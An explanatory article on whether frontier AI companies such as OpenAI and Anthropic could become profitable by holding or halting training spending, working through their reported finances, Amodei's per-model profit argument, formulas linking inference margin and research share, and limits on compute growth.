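# Whether AI companies can become profitable by halting frontier training once investment stops growing

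## How a frontier AI company earns and spends its money

A frontier AI company develops frontier models, which are some of the most capable AI models at a given time, and sells access to them. This is the whole business of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Google does the same inside a much larger firm. These companies spend heavily on the next model while they earn money from the present one, and for most of their history OpenAI and Anthropic have spent more than they earned. Some people conclude that the losses are nearly voluntary, because the companies could stop developing new models, or stop increasing what they spend on each one, and profit from the models they already have.

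In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. (An S-1 is the prospectus a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public.) Research and development cost $9.7 billion, four times as much as serving, and the company had an operating loss of $693 million. Removing research and development from these accounts would turn the loss into a profit, but it is much harder to estimate how long customers would have kept paying for a model that had no successor.

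### Training, inference and research compute

A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. A company first trains the model to predict text across an enormous body of writing. It then has the model attempt tasks such as mathematics and programming problems, and reinforces the approaches that succeed. The cost of a training run does not depend on how many people later use the model.

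Inference, or serving, means running the finished model to answer users' requests. It is a recurring cost because every request takes some computing. If customers double their usage, the company needs roughly twice the capacity, unless it finds a more efficient way to run the model.

Research compute is all the computing capacity a company uses to develop models, including experiments and failed runs as well as the final training run. This makes it hard to say what any single model cost. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) tried to estimate the cost of developing OpenAI's GPT-5. They found no clean way to decide whether to include work on the earlier models that led up to it, or experiments that changed nothing in the final product. The research share, written s, avoids this difficulty because it covers the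 whole company. It is the fraction of a company's computing spend that goes to research compute rather than to inference.

### Where a dollar of revenue goes

Frontier AI companies earn most of their revenue from usage fees and subscriptions. According to Kahn, about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage. OpenAI has far more consumers, many of whom pay nothing. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that free users took up 40% to 50% of OpenAI's serving compute in 2025.

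Their estimates cover August to December 2025, when GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model. For every dollar of revenue, OpenAI spent about 70 cents on inference compute for paying and free users together. It spent another 15 to 20 cents on staff who ran the existing products, though this figure is uncertain because it assumes that 40% of staff costs went to operations and the rest to research. Sales and marketing took 8 cents, and lawyers, offices and administration about 3, which brings the total to about the whole dollar. OpenAI also owed Microsoft, its main cloud partner, roughly 20 cents under a revenue-sharing deal, though neither company has publicly confirmed the rate. These figures exclude research and development, on which OpenAI spent about $15 billion in 2025, or about $1.15 for every dollar of its $13.1 billion in revenue.

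For every dollar Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026, it spent 15 cents on serving, 60 on research and development, and 30 on everything else, slightly more than a dollar in total. Its computing bill for all purposes, including serving, was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Research and development alone came to $9.7 billion, so Kahn cannot be right to describe all of it as computing and infrastructure. The part that wasn't computing was presumably mostly researchers' pay.

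The 30 cents for everything else includes payments to cloud partners. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, Anthropic counts the full bill as revenue and books the cloud provider's cut as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. A company that counted only the money it kept would report lower revenue from the same sales. The two companies' serving costs, 70 cents and 15 cents, are therefore not fully comparable, though accounting differences are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

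### Four measures of profit

People who argue about whether AI companies make money often use different measures. A hypothetical company with $100 million in annual revenue can show how these measures differ.

| Invented company, one year | $ million |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 |
| Computing that served customers | −40 |
| **Gross profit** | **60** |
| Research compute | −40 |
| Research staff | −10 |
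| Sales, administration and cloud partners' share | −20 |
| **Operating loss** | **−10** |

The gross margin on inference, written m, is the fraction of revenue left after the company pays for the computing that serves its customers. Here it is 60%. The company spends $80 million on computing, half of it on research, so its research share is 50%. Operating profit is revenue minus all the costs of running the business, including research. Here the company has an operating loss of $10 million.

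Cash flow tracks the money that moved in and out of the company. If staff took $8 million of their pay in shares and customers paid $12 million in advance for next year's usage, the company would end the year with $10 million more in the bank than it started with, despite its operating loss.

Net profit or loss, the bottom line of the accounts, includes financial items that have little to do with selling AI. Suppose the company once borrowed from investors through notes that convert into shares. Its share price has since risen sharply, making the notes worth $200 million more. Accounting rules require the company to record that increase as a cost, which brings its net loss to $210 million even though it has paid out no extra cash.

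Anthropic's reported results vary widely with the measure used. For the first half of 2026, it reported an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) attributes $72.4 billion of the net loss to non-cash changes in the value of financial instruments. Cash flow over the same six months was positive, at $3.9 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Sacra, an investor research site, gives Anthropic's third-quarter operating margin as minus 3%, or plus 15% on the company's "adjusted" basis, which excludes pay in shares and non-cash charitable contributions. The adjusted figure slightly overstates profitability, since staff who received no shares would want higher salaries.

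Operating profit and cash flow are the most relevant measures for judging a halt. If the invented company ended all its research and nothing else changed, its $10 million operating loss would become a $40 million profit. This assumes that revenue would stay at $100 million without new models and that the company could stop paying for the research computers the day it stopped using them. The second assumption is doubtful because of how these companies buy computing.

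### Why companies order computing years ahead

Before anyone can run a model in a data centre, somebody has to build it, connect it to a power supply and fill it with chips. Building or reserving this capacity takes "a year or two", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel early in 2026 in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. At the start of that year he was therefore choosing how much computing Anthropic would have in 2027, without knowing how many customers it would have by then. A company that buys enough for tenfold growth can go bankrupt if it grows only fivefold, while one that buys too little has to turn customers away or rent extra machines at short notice.

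AI companies pay more for computing when they rent it late. In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million, its first according to Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*. In the third quarter it lost $567 million on much higher revenue. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had bought $5 billion of computing under short-term deals, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts, and had booked $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without those charges it would have made a profit even with the short-term deals. The $5 billion is the full price of that computing, including what it would have cost under longer contracts, so nobody outside the company can tell how much Anthropic would have saved by ordering earlier.

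The long lead time also ties research to sales in a way that ordinary accounts don't show. As Amodei described it to Patel, a company fixes its total computing first, and demand then determines how much of it goes to customers. If demand exceeds the forecast, the company earns more but has less capacity left for research. If demand falls short, the spare capacity goes to research, and the company trains stronger models at a loss. Research computing is therefore partly an investment and partly a use for unsold capacity, and a good or bad year may reflect a forecasting error made long before.

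A company that halted frontier training would still have to take and pay for the machines it had ordered a year or two earlier. Rijo counts about $895 billion in Anthropic's contracts for future years, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Kahn points out that Anthropic owes much of this however little its customers use, while many of those customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

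### What stopping can mean

The other assumption, that revenue would hold up, depends on what exactly the company stops doing and on whether its rivals stop as well.

The mildest change, called constant-budget training here, is for a company to keep training new frontier models but spend about the same on each. It might choose to do this, or it might have to once investors have no more money to give.

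In a full halt, a company trains no new frontier models and relies on revenue from its existing ones. It can still update them with smaller training runs, for example to correct faults or add knowledge of recent events. The strictest version of a full halt ends these updates too, so the models gradually become outdated.

The line between an update and a new model is unclear, and product names are a poor guide to it. Sevilla and colleagues counted GPT-5.1 as part of the GPT-5 generation but treated GPT-5.2 as its successor, because GPT-5.2 had more recent training data and, reportedly, a new architecture. A company that promised to train no new frontier models could still release a lot by calling its releases updates.

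A full halt is unilateral if one company stops while its rivals continue, and collective if every frontier company stops. Constant-budget training can also be unilateral or collective, which makes six situations.

| What stops | One company stops, rivals continue | Every frontier company stops |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training budgets | It spends the same on each new model while rivals spend more | New models keep coming, and better ones depend on better methods or cheaper computing |
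| New frontier models | It maintains an ageing model and sells it against newer ones | Companies compete with the models they have, plus updates |
| All training | Its model stays fixed while rivals' models improve | Every company's models stay fixed |

Whether halting frontier training would make a company profitable depends on which of the six cases in the table applies, and people who disagree about it are often thinking of different cases.

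### Who makes the claim, and who doubts it

Sevilla and colleagues trace the optimistic view to Amodei and to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It holds that each model earns enough to cover its own development, and that the company loses money only because it is already paying for a bigger successor. Amodei illustrated this for Patel with a round-number example in which the company loses money even though every model is profitable. Writers on AI forums go further, arguing that if the whole industry lost its funding, no company could train a better model, so companies would keep selling their existing models at a profit for as long as people wanted them.

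Sevilla and colleagues note that both executives have an obvious interest in presenting their finances favorably. The researchers checked OpenAI's numbers and found that they did not support the favorable account. OpenAI spent more on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release than it made in gross profit during the four months that GPT-5 was its leading model. The researchers attribute this to GPT-5's short tenure, since a Google model had arguably overtaken it within three months. They still think it very possible that AI companies will eventually become profitable.

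Patel objected that a company that stopped training would have perhaps two months of profit before it lost its lead and its margins. Amodei did not dispute this, and had said earlier in the conversation that a company that only served its current models would fall behind and lose its customers. He expects profits to come later, when training budgets have grown as large as they can and each new model costs roughly as much as the last.

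## Why rising training budgets produce losses

Amodei expects profits once training budgets level off, mostly because of timing. A company pays to train a model in one year and collects most of that model's revenue in the next. If each model costs several times as much as the last, the company is always paying for an expensive model with revenue from a much cheaper one.

### Each model as a separate company

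Amodei explained this in August 2025 on *Cheeky Pint*, the podcast of Stripe co-founder John Collison. In his example, a company spends $100 million on training a model in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. During 2024 the company also trains a $1 billion model, which brings in $2 billion in 2025. That year it spends $10 billion on the next one. Each model that has reached customers has earned twice what it cost to train, but the company looks like it is failing because its annual loss grows from $100 million to $800 million to $8 billion.

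Amodei suggests thinking of each model as a separate company. The parent firm loses money because it starts another one every year, and each new one needs ten times as much capital as the last. He compares this to a drug company that develops one drug, then ten if that works, then a hundred.

Amodei's example ends in 2025. The table below extends it by a year for three possible training budgets, assuming that the $10 billion model also earns twice its cost. The last column subtracts serving costs, which Amodei left out and which are assumed here to be half of revenue.

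| Year ($ billion) | Revenue | Training the next model | Result | Result after serving costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2024 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| 2025 | 2 | 10 | −8 | −9 |
| 2026, budget grows tenfold again | 20 | 100 | −80 | −90 |
| 2026, budget stays at $10 billion | 20 | 10 | +10 | 0 |
| 2026, no new model | 20 | 0 | +20 | +10 |

Revenue in 2026 is $20 billion in all three cases, because customers are paying for a model that already exists. The $100 billion gap between the best and worst results comes entirely from spending on the next model. People who think AI companies lose money by choice have something like the bottom two rows in mind.

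Serving costs make a large difference to those rows. Amodei mentioned them to Collison but asked him to assume that the model still came out ahead. A model with revenue of twice its training cost makes a profit only if serving takes less than half of that revenue. Sevilla and colleagues estimated a gross margin of about 30% for GPT-5. At that margin, two dollars of revenue would leave about 60 cents to cover each dollar of training cost. When Collison suggested that models pay back their cost in nine to twelve months, Amodei declined to make any specific claim and said only that the business was "very viable" when viewed model by model.

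Six months later, he gave Patel a version that included the cost of serving the model. In it, a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to serve, and brings in $4 billion, so it earns a $2 billion profit over its life. The company still loses $7 billion that year because it is spending $10 billion on a successor. If it had spent only $1 billion on the successor, it would have made a $2 billion profit. The revenue per dollar of training doubled from $2 to $4 between the two interviews, which is a good reason to treat both sets of numbers as illustrations rather than as evidence about Anthropic's finances.

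The example also depends on how much customers will pay for better models. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, a commentary on the Collison interview, points out that each model has to keep returning about twice its training cost, and that customers have to value each improvement enough for that to happen. Amodei argues that they will, because a tenfold increase in training spending might turn a model from a smart undergraduate into a smart PhD student, and a pharmaceutical company will often say the better one is worth about ten times as much. That is plausible for one kind of customer, but scaling laws, which relate the computing used in training to a model's prediction errors, don't imply that revenue will grow in proportion to training spending. If the tenfold increase had raised revenue only fivefold, the $10 billion model would have brought in $10 billion. Serving would have used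 half of that, leaving $5 billion, or half of what the model cost to train. Dubach adds that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, could shorten the period in which an expensive model earns a premium.

Much depends on the last model in the series, because when budgets grow tenfold each time, the newest model accounts for about 90% of all the company's training spending. Success with earlier models therefore offers little protection. Amodei told Collison that the growth could end in two ways. Models might become too large to scale any further, leaving a very profitable business, or they might stop getting better, in which case the company would have spent a lot of money for nothing. Suppose the second happened to the $100 billion model in the table, and it sold no better than its predecessor. With serving at half of revenue, the company would lose $90 billion in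 2026 and then earn $10 billion a year, provided it trained nothing else. It would need nine years to recover the loss, and no frontier model has stayed competitive for nearly that long.

### When a company with a constant budget makes a profit

Amodei gives each model a single training cost in both of his examples, but that cost depends on how much of the research behind the model is counted. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* used stock-market filings from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and an earlier estimate for OpenAI, and found that most research compute went to experiments and other work outside the final runs. A model could therefore earn twice the cost of its final run and still not cover the research behind it. Amodei's other description of the business avoids this problem because it covers all of the company's computing.

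Suppose a company spends K on computing every year, with research share s and gross margin on inference m. It spends sK on research compute and (1 − s)K on inference. Since serving takes a fraction 1 − m of revenue, dividing the inference bill by that fraction gives the revenue:

revenue = (1 − s)K / (1 − m)

Subtracting the whole computing bill, K, leaves

profit before other costs = K(m − s) / (1 − m)

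A company makes a profit only when its margin, m, is larger than the share of its computing that goes to research, s. With a 60% margin and no other costs, it can put up to 60% of its computing into research before it starts losing money.

In the example Amodei gave Patel, a company pays $100 billion a year for computing and uses half of it for inference, which supports $150 billion of revenue. Inference therefore costs a third of revenue, which makes m two thirds, and s is one half. The formula gives a profit of $50 billion, matching Amodei's figure.

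Patel asked why a company that believed in rapid progress would devote only half of its computing to research. At a research share of 70%, the company would have only $30 billion of inference and $90 billion of revenue, and its $50 billion profit would become a $10 billion loss. Each dollar of computing it moved from customers to research would cost it three dollars in sales. Amodei replied that the extra research would not be worth it. Returns to research computing are roughly logarithmic, meaning that each doubling yields the same improvement, so the 1.4-fold increase from $50 billion to $70 billion would produce only a slightly better model. He thinks companies will settle somewhere in the middle, because a company that did no research would lose its customers, and one that did only research would have no revenue to help it raise money or order more computing.

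The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the research share will stay below the margin, though. A company with a high margin has more money to spend on research, and a reason to spend it when a rival has a larger budget. Amodei predicts that the research share will settle below the margin, but that depends on how a handful of competitors behave. His main comparison is cloud computing, where high entry costs have left three or four firms making moderate profits. But cloud companies don't have to replace their whole product every few months, so some readers will find Patel's worry more convincing.

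### Why growth raises the margin a company needs

The formula above describes a company whose computing stays constant from year to year. A growing company has to do research on the scale of the business it expects to become. In *All of Vladimir_Nesov's Comments + Replies*, a collection of posts on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov argued that OpenAI was losing money "only if you include all the R&D", and that it could trim research without losing much ground once capabilities stopped improving quickly.

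According to Nesov's LessWrong comments, a company wants as much research compute this year as it will use for inference next year. At a 50% margin with no growth, the company can afford this because half of its compute serves customers and earns enough to pay for the other half as well. If it expects to need three times as much compute next year, it wants research compute equal to one and a half times everything it has now. It can ease the shortage by selling more through cloud providers, on worse terms, and keeping its own machines for research.

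Nesov worked with particular numbers, and the general formula here is a restatement of his rule. Call this year's spending on inference I, and suppose that next year's inference will need g times as much computing. Research compute then costs gI this year, and the total bill is (1 + g)I. Revenue is I / (1 − m). The company breaks even or better when

g ≤ m / (1 − m)

This is the same condition as before, because under the matching rule the research share is g / (1 + g). The table shows the margin a company needs at different growth rates, and how much it would make or lose at a 75% margin.

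| Computing needed next year | Research share, and margin needed to break even | Result at a 75% margin, per $100 spent on inference |
|---|---|---|
| Same as this year | 50% | +$200 |
| Twice as much | 67% | +$100 |
| Three times as much | 75% | 0 |
| Ten times as much | 91% | −$700 |

The bottom row is a scaled-down version of Amodei's $7 billion loss, since the company in that example spends ten times as much on training as on inference. The third row is closer to the industry as he described it to Patel, with computing growing about threefold a year. A company in that position breaks even at a 75% margin. If growth then stopped, it would make a $200 profit for every $100 it spent on inference, even after spending $100 on research. So under this rule a company could become profitable by holding its training budget constant, without halting training, provided its margin held.

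Nesov's rule is a guess about how companies plan, and the result is sensitive to it. A company that needed only half as much research compute as next year's inference could triple in size at a 60% margin. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 fit Nesov's stricter rule fairly well. The company spent $2.4 billion on serving and about $6.5 billion on other computing, or 2.7 times as much, which is roughly what the rule would predict for a company planning to nearly triple. The match may be a coincidence, since half a year at one company is very little evidence, and some of the $6.5 billion may not have been research.

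### Profit as a forecasting error

Amodei told Patel that a company makes a profit when it underestimates demand and a loss when it overestimates it, because demand determines how much computing is left for research. His hypothetical company has $100 billion of computing and plans to use half of it for customers. If they need $70 billion of inference, revenue rises to $210 billion and profit to $110 billion, but only $30 billion of computing is left for research. The company breaks even when demand is a third below the forecast. If customers need just $30 billion of inference, it has $70 billion left for research and loses $10 billion. It would lose the same amount if it deliberately put 70% of its computing into research, so an outsider could not tell from its accounts whether it had an ambitious research program or too few customers.

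Patel asked whether Anthropic's forecast of a profit in 2028 meant that it was systematically buying too little computing. Amodei said no, arguing that a company that predicted demand correctly every year would be profitable every year, as long as its margin stayed above its research share. He also said Anthropic could be profitable as early as 2026 if revenue grew fast enough.

Fortune (2026), citing documents for prospective investors, reported that the company's revenue rose from $4.73 billion in the first quarter of that year to more than $11.5 billion in the second, when it made the operating profit described earlier. It is unlikely that anyone had ordered computing a year or two ahead for that much demand. So far this fits Amodei's account, in which unexpected demand produces profit.

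The third quarter fits Amodei's simplified model less neatly. Revenue rose again, to $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), but the company returned to an operating loss. This can't happen in the model, because the amount of computing is fixed and every extra customer displaces research that earns nothing. Anthropic, however, could rent more machines at short notice. The donation charges described earlier account for the loss itself, but the expensive rentals still reduced what the company gained from the extra sales. A company that underestimates demand can give up research, pay more for computing or turn customers away, and only giving up research produces the large profits in Amodei's example.

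The effect of halting frontier training is hard to judge from one profitable quarter, because some of the profit may have come from cutting back work on the next model. A company can't do that for long if it still intends to release one.

### Costs and reactions outside the formulas

The formulas count only computing costs, so they imply that Anthropic should have been comfortably profitable in the first half of 2026, when it had an operating loss. Its margin was about 85% and its research share at most 73%, and revenue exceeded the computing bill by about $7.4 billion. But the company spent roughly $8 billion on everything else, including researchers' pay, sales and payments to cloud partners.

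These costs are easy to add. If they take a fraction c of revenue, the company makes a profit only when

m > s + c(1 − s)

If other costs take 30% of revenue, a company that uses half its computing for research needs a margin above 65% to make a profit, compared with 50% without those costs. Under Nesov's rule, a company that triples its computing needs a margin of about 83%.

Some companies might lose money even without research spending. Replying to Nesov, the commenter Randaly estimated that serving and related costs took about 75% of a typical AI company's revenue. After Microsoft's 20% share, OpenAI had 5% left to cover administration and any interest on its future debts. Epoch AI put Anthropic's 2025 expenses at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models. The remaining $5.6 billion was more than Anthropic's revenue of $4.5 billion.

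The formulas also treat the margin as fixed, although prices can change quickly. Randaly argued that when every company learns to serve models more cheaply, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers. Prices can also fall when serving costs don't. If a company charges $100 for work that costs it $25 to serve, and a rival forces it to halve the price, its margin drops from 75% to 50%. If the company uses half its computing for research, it would go from a large profit to none.

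For anyone considering a halt, the formula's most serious omission is that revenue depends on research. Setting the research share to zero in Amodei's $100 billion example gives a profit of $200 billion. To earn that, the company would have to move all its research machines to inference and find customers for them, doubling its sales just as it stopped improving its product. If sales stayed at $150 billion and it still had to pay for the idle machines, its profit would remain at $50 billion. If it could get rid of those machines at no cost, its profit would double to $100 billion.

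Even that assumes customers keep paying the old price. Patel argued that a company's margin depends on how much better its model is than the alternatives, so a company that stopped frontier training while its rivals continued would probably have to charge less. If it kept all its customers but cut prices by a third, revenue would fall to $100 billion and, with the idle machines still on its books, it would make no profit.

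## When investment would stop growing, and what constant-budget training would look like

Amodei expects training budgets to level off because the economy will eventually be too small to pay for an industry whose computing triples every year.

### How long computing can keep tripling

Amodei told Patel early in 2026 that the AI industry was building perhaps 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity that year, and that the figure was roughly tripling each year. (The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they draw.) He put the cost of each gigawatt at $10 billion to $15 billion a year. Even with AI's help, he expects the economy to grow by only 10% to 20% a year.

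The table below projects his figures forward from 12.5 gigawatts at $12 billion per gigawatt, assuming world output of $120 trillion in 2026. The last column uses 3% growth, which is closer to the world economy's usual rate.

| Year | Annual cost of that year's new computing | Share of world output, economy growing 15% a year | Share of world output, economy growing 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.15 trillion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
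| 2028 | $1.35 trillion | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| 2029 | $4 trillion | 2% | 3% |
| 2030 | $12 trillion | 6% | 9% |
| 2031 | $36 trillion | 15% | 26% |
| 2032 | $109 trillion | 39% | 76% |
| 2033 | $328 trillion | 103% | 222% |

Patel objected that AI would enlarge the economy, so the money available for computing isn't fixed. Amodei agreed that the economy would grow, but said it would grow far more slowly than computing. The table supports this, since raising economic growth from 3% to 15% delays the point at which computing would cost as much as total world output by only about nine months. The real limit must come well before that, because people also need food and housing. On these assumptions, tripling could continue for perhaps four or five more years, or slightly less if the cost includes machines from earlier years, which would add about half as much again.

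### Limits that could come sooner

Much of the money for data centres comes from a few large technology companies, which have mostly paid for them out of their own profits, but this is becoming difficult. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks capital expenditure at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, whose combined free cash flow, the money left over after running costs and investment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. Free cash flow was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta in the latest quarter. A company with negative free cash flow has to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep increasing its investment.

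OpenAI and Anthropic have depended on outside investors from the start. Some writers on AI forums think either company could raise another $250 billion to $500 billion while still losing money, but probably not $1 trillion. Others reply that the stock market could supply more, because many people want to own shares in AI companies.

But stock-market investors have limits too. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its value on October 29, 2026, its worst trading day ever. Its cloud revenue had more than doubled, but its total revenue and earnings fell short of expectations and its search business was growing more slowly. Microsoft's shares rose about 4% after it reported strong sales, even though it planned to spend about $170 billion that year. Investors seem willing to pay for a lot of computing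 as long as sales keep up, so the limit on capital depends partly on customer demand.

Demand is the limit that worries Amodei most, because a company that commits to $1 trillion of computing a year could go bankrupt even with revenue of $800 billion. He is fairly confident about how soon AI will become capable enough to earn that much, but much less sure when customers will start paying for it. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, Ma (2026) quotes him as saying the delay between the two could be one or two years, or conceivably five.

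If computing reached $4 trillion in 2029, as projected above, AI companies would need $6 trillion of revenue to match Amodei's example of a profitable company, which has $150 billion of revenue for every $100 billion of computing. That $6 trillion would be about an eighth of the $50 trillion that Patel says the world pays in wages each year. Amodei might not think this absurd, because he finds it hard to imagine that AI revenue won't reach trillions before 2030. But a company that expects the money two years later has to order far less computing now.

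The supply of chips and power also limits growth. Amodei said nobody could buy $10 trillion of computing for 2027, because the world can't produce that much. According to Fitzgerald, Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Microsoft's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. Amodei's rough figure of 300 gigawatts for the industry in 2029 is more than half the average electricity use of the United States.

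Profits depend heavily on which limit comes first. If chips or power run short, an AI company can sell all the capacity it has, probably at good prices. If demand runs short, it has to keep paying for capacity it can't sell.

### Whether spending is still growing

Spending was still growing quickly in late 2026. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch AI (You), reports that Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year and up from $433 million in all of 2023.

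Spending by the companies that build the data centres is growing more slowly. Fitzgerald's four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and he thinks a trillion dollars in 2027 is likely. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the analysts TrendForce, who expect the combined spending of nine large American and Chinese companies to more than double to $957 billion in 2026, then rise by 60% to over $1.5 trillion in 2027. The growth rate would fall, but the increase in dollars would be larger in 2027 than in 2026.

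These totals are the full price of building data centres, so they aren't comparable with Amodei's yearly cost per gigawatt. They do suggest that growth may slow gradually instead of stopping in a particular year. If spending kept rising by 60% a year after 2027, it would pass a tenth of world output around 2032, assuming 3% economic growth. For a while, AI developers could still grow faster than their suppliers by using a larger share of the suppliers' machines, but that source of growth is also limited.

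### How models improve on a constant budget

Amodei expects companies to keep training on a constant budget instead of halting, though spending might still rise slightly. Models would keep improving because researchers would keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing, which is called algorithmic progress. Researchers usually measure it by how much the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls each year. Chips also improve, so a constant budget buys somewhat more computing over time.

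*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given capability about sixfold a year. The paper combines results from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale of capability. It isolates the effect of extra computing by comparing models within three generations of Meta's Llama family, because each generation used one training recipe at several sizes. It then attributes the remaining improvement in frontier models to better methods.

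Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 points a year on the researchers' scale, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute fixed, it would still have risen by about 0.3 points a year, so a 0.55-point gain would take about 22 months instead of 12. The researchers also converted their scale into the length of the tasks that models can complete. With fixed compute, that length would grow about threefold a year instead of 7.6-fold.

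These estimates are very uncertain. Depending on which Llama generation they used, the yearly efficiency gain ranged from nothing to fiftyfold, and the improvement at fixed compute from 0.1 to 0.5 points. At 0.5 points, customers would hardly notice that budgets had stopped growing, but at 0.1 they would wait more than five years for another step like the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

Anthropic published more recent evidence in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), discussed how AI companies might agree on a slower pace of development. He wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used fewer than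 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. On LessWrong, backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that this total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks. Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more.

Kaplan also gave examples of models that improved without getting better at predicting text. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) were almost equally good at it, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Radar Digital attributes such gains to reinforcement learning, which also takes computing power.

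Anthropic trained better models without enormous final runs, but its total spending on computing was growing about fourfold a year, so its experience is limited evidence of what a constant budget would allow. Across the industry, most research compute goes to experiments, and Kaplan himself calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The estimate by Ho and colleagues has a similar weakness, because it holds only the final training run constant. Researchers found the better methods while their budgets for experiments were growing rapidly. If those budgets stopped growing too, progress would probably fall below 0.3 points a year, unless AI systems took over enough of the research to make up for it.

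Some kinds of progress may also be harder to continue than others. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using every combination of public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year, much slower than the sixfold estimate. But the experiment was tiny by industry standards and left out reinforcement learning.

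Patel and Han think the new designs were valuable mainly because they made much larger training runs possible. If so, a company that never increased the size of its runs would gain less from that sort of research. Gains from data are limited for a different reason. No new source of text comparable to the internet is being produced, and filtering the existing text more carefully can only help so much. Text written by AI models might make up for this, but Patel and Han didn't test it. More optimistically, they say that choosing data is largely a matter of trying things and measuring the results, which AI researchers could do well.

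### How much research a company would still pay for

The returns to research spending determine how much a company would still spend once its budget stopped growing. Amodei assumes logarithmic returns, which make the first few billion dollars extremely valuable and the last few much less so.

Doubling training compute adds roughly 0.12 points of capability, or two and a half months of progress at the recent pace, based on figures from Ho and colleagues. The increase from $50 billion to $70 billion that Amodei dismissed would add about 0.06 points, or five weeks of progress, and would cost the company in his example $60 billion a year in revenue. This estimate understates the benefit of research, because more experiments might also lead to better methods, but it shows why he thought the extra spending was poor value.

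The same reasoning gives a formula for the best research budget. In Amodei's example, every dollar of computing that serves customers brings in three dollars of revenue. Suppose that doubling research spending would produce a better model, for which customers would pay an extra D dollars a year. With logarithmic returns, the next dollar of research is worth D divided by (R ln 2), where R is the current research budget. The company should keep moving computing into research until that falls to three dollars, which happens at

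R = D / (3 ln 2), or about 0.48 × D

| Extra revenue from doubling research (D) | Best research budget, out of $100 billion of computing |
|---|---|
| $20 billion a year | $10 billion |
| $100 billion a year | $48 billion |
| $200 billion a year | $96 billion |

So logarithmic returns explain why a company wouldn't cut research to zero, but not why it would settle near half. A company with revenue of about $150 billion would do that only if doubling its research were worth about $100 billion a year. Doubling could easily be worth more if a rival were about to overtake the company, since it would be defending its existing revenue as well as trying to earn more. Amodei suggested that a company already spending $50 billion on research might do better to put the next $20 billion into serving customers or hiring engineers. Patel still suspected that the returns to research would stay high, because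 an extra genius may be very valuable even to a company that already has many.

### Patel's objection that there is no steady state

Patel's deeper objection was that a company has to keep improving its model forever if its margin depends on having a better model than its rivals. He concluded that Amodei's equilibrium "requires there never to be a steady state".

Amodei denied this, again comparing AI to cloud computing, which has high entry costs. He argued that AI models differ from one another more than cloud services do, and that a newcomer would have to risk perhaps $100 billion to enter a market where its own arrival would lower profits.

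Algorithmic progress weakens the argument about entry costs. If the computing needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a rival that knew the new methods could match a $10 billion model for about $1.7 billion a year later and $280 million the year after. High entry costs therefore protect companies at the frontier more than those relying on an old model, which rivals can soon match. Patel added that few technologies spread as quickly as improvements in AI algorithms. That spread matters more on constant budgets, because companies could no longer pull ahead by outspending one another and would depend more on ideas, which are easier to copy than data centres. Amodei conceded that AI systems able to build other AI systems might remove every company's advantage, though he thought this would affect the whole economy and was still some way off.

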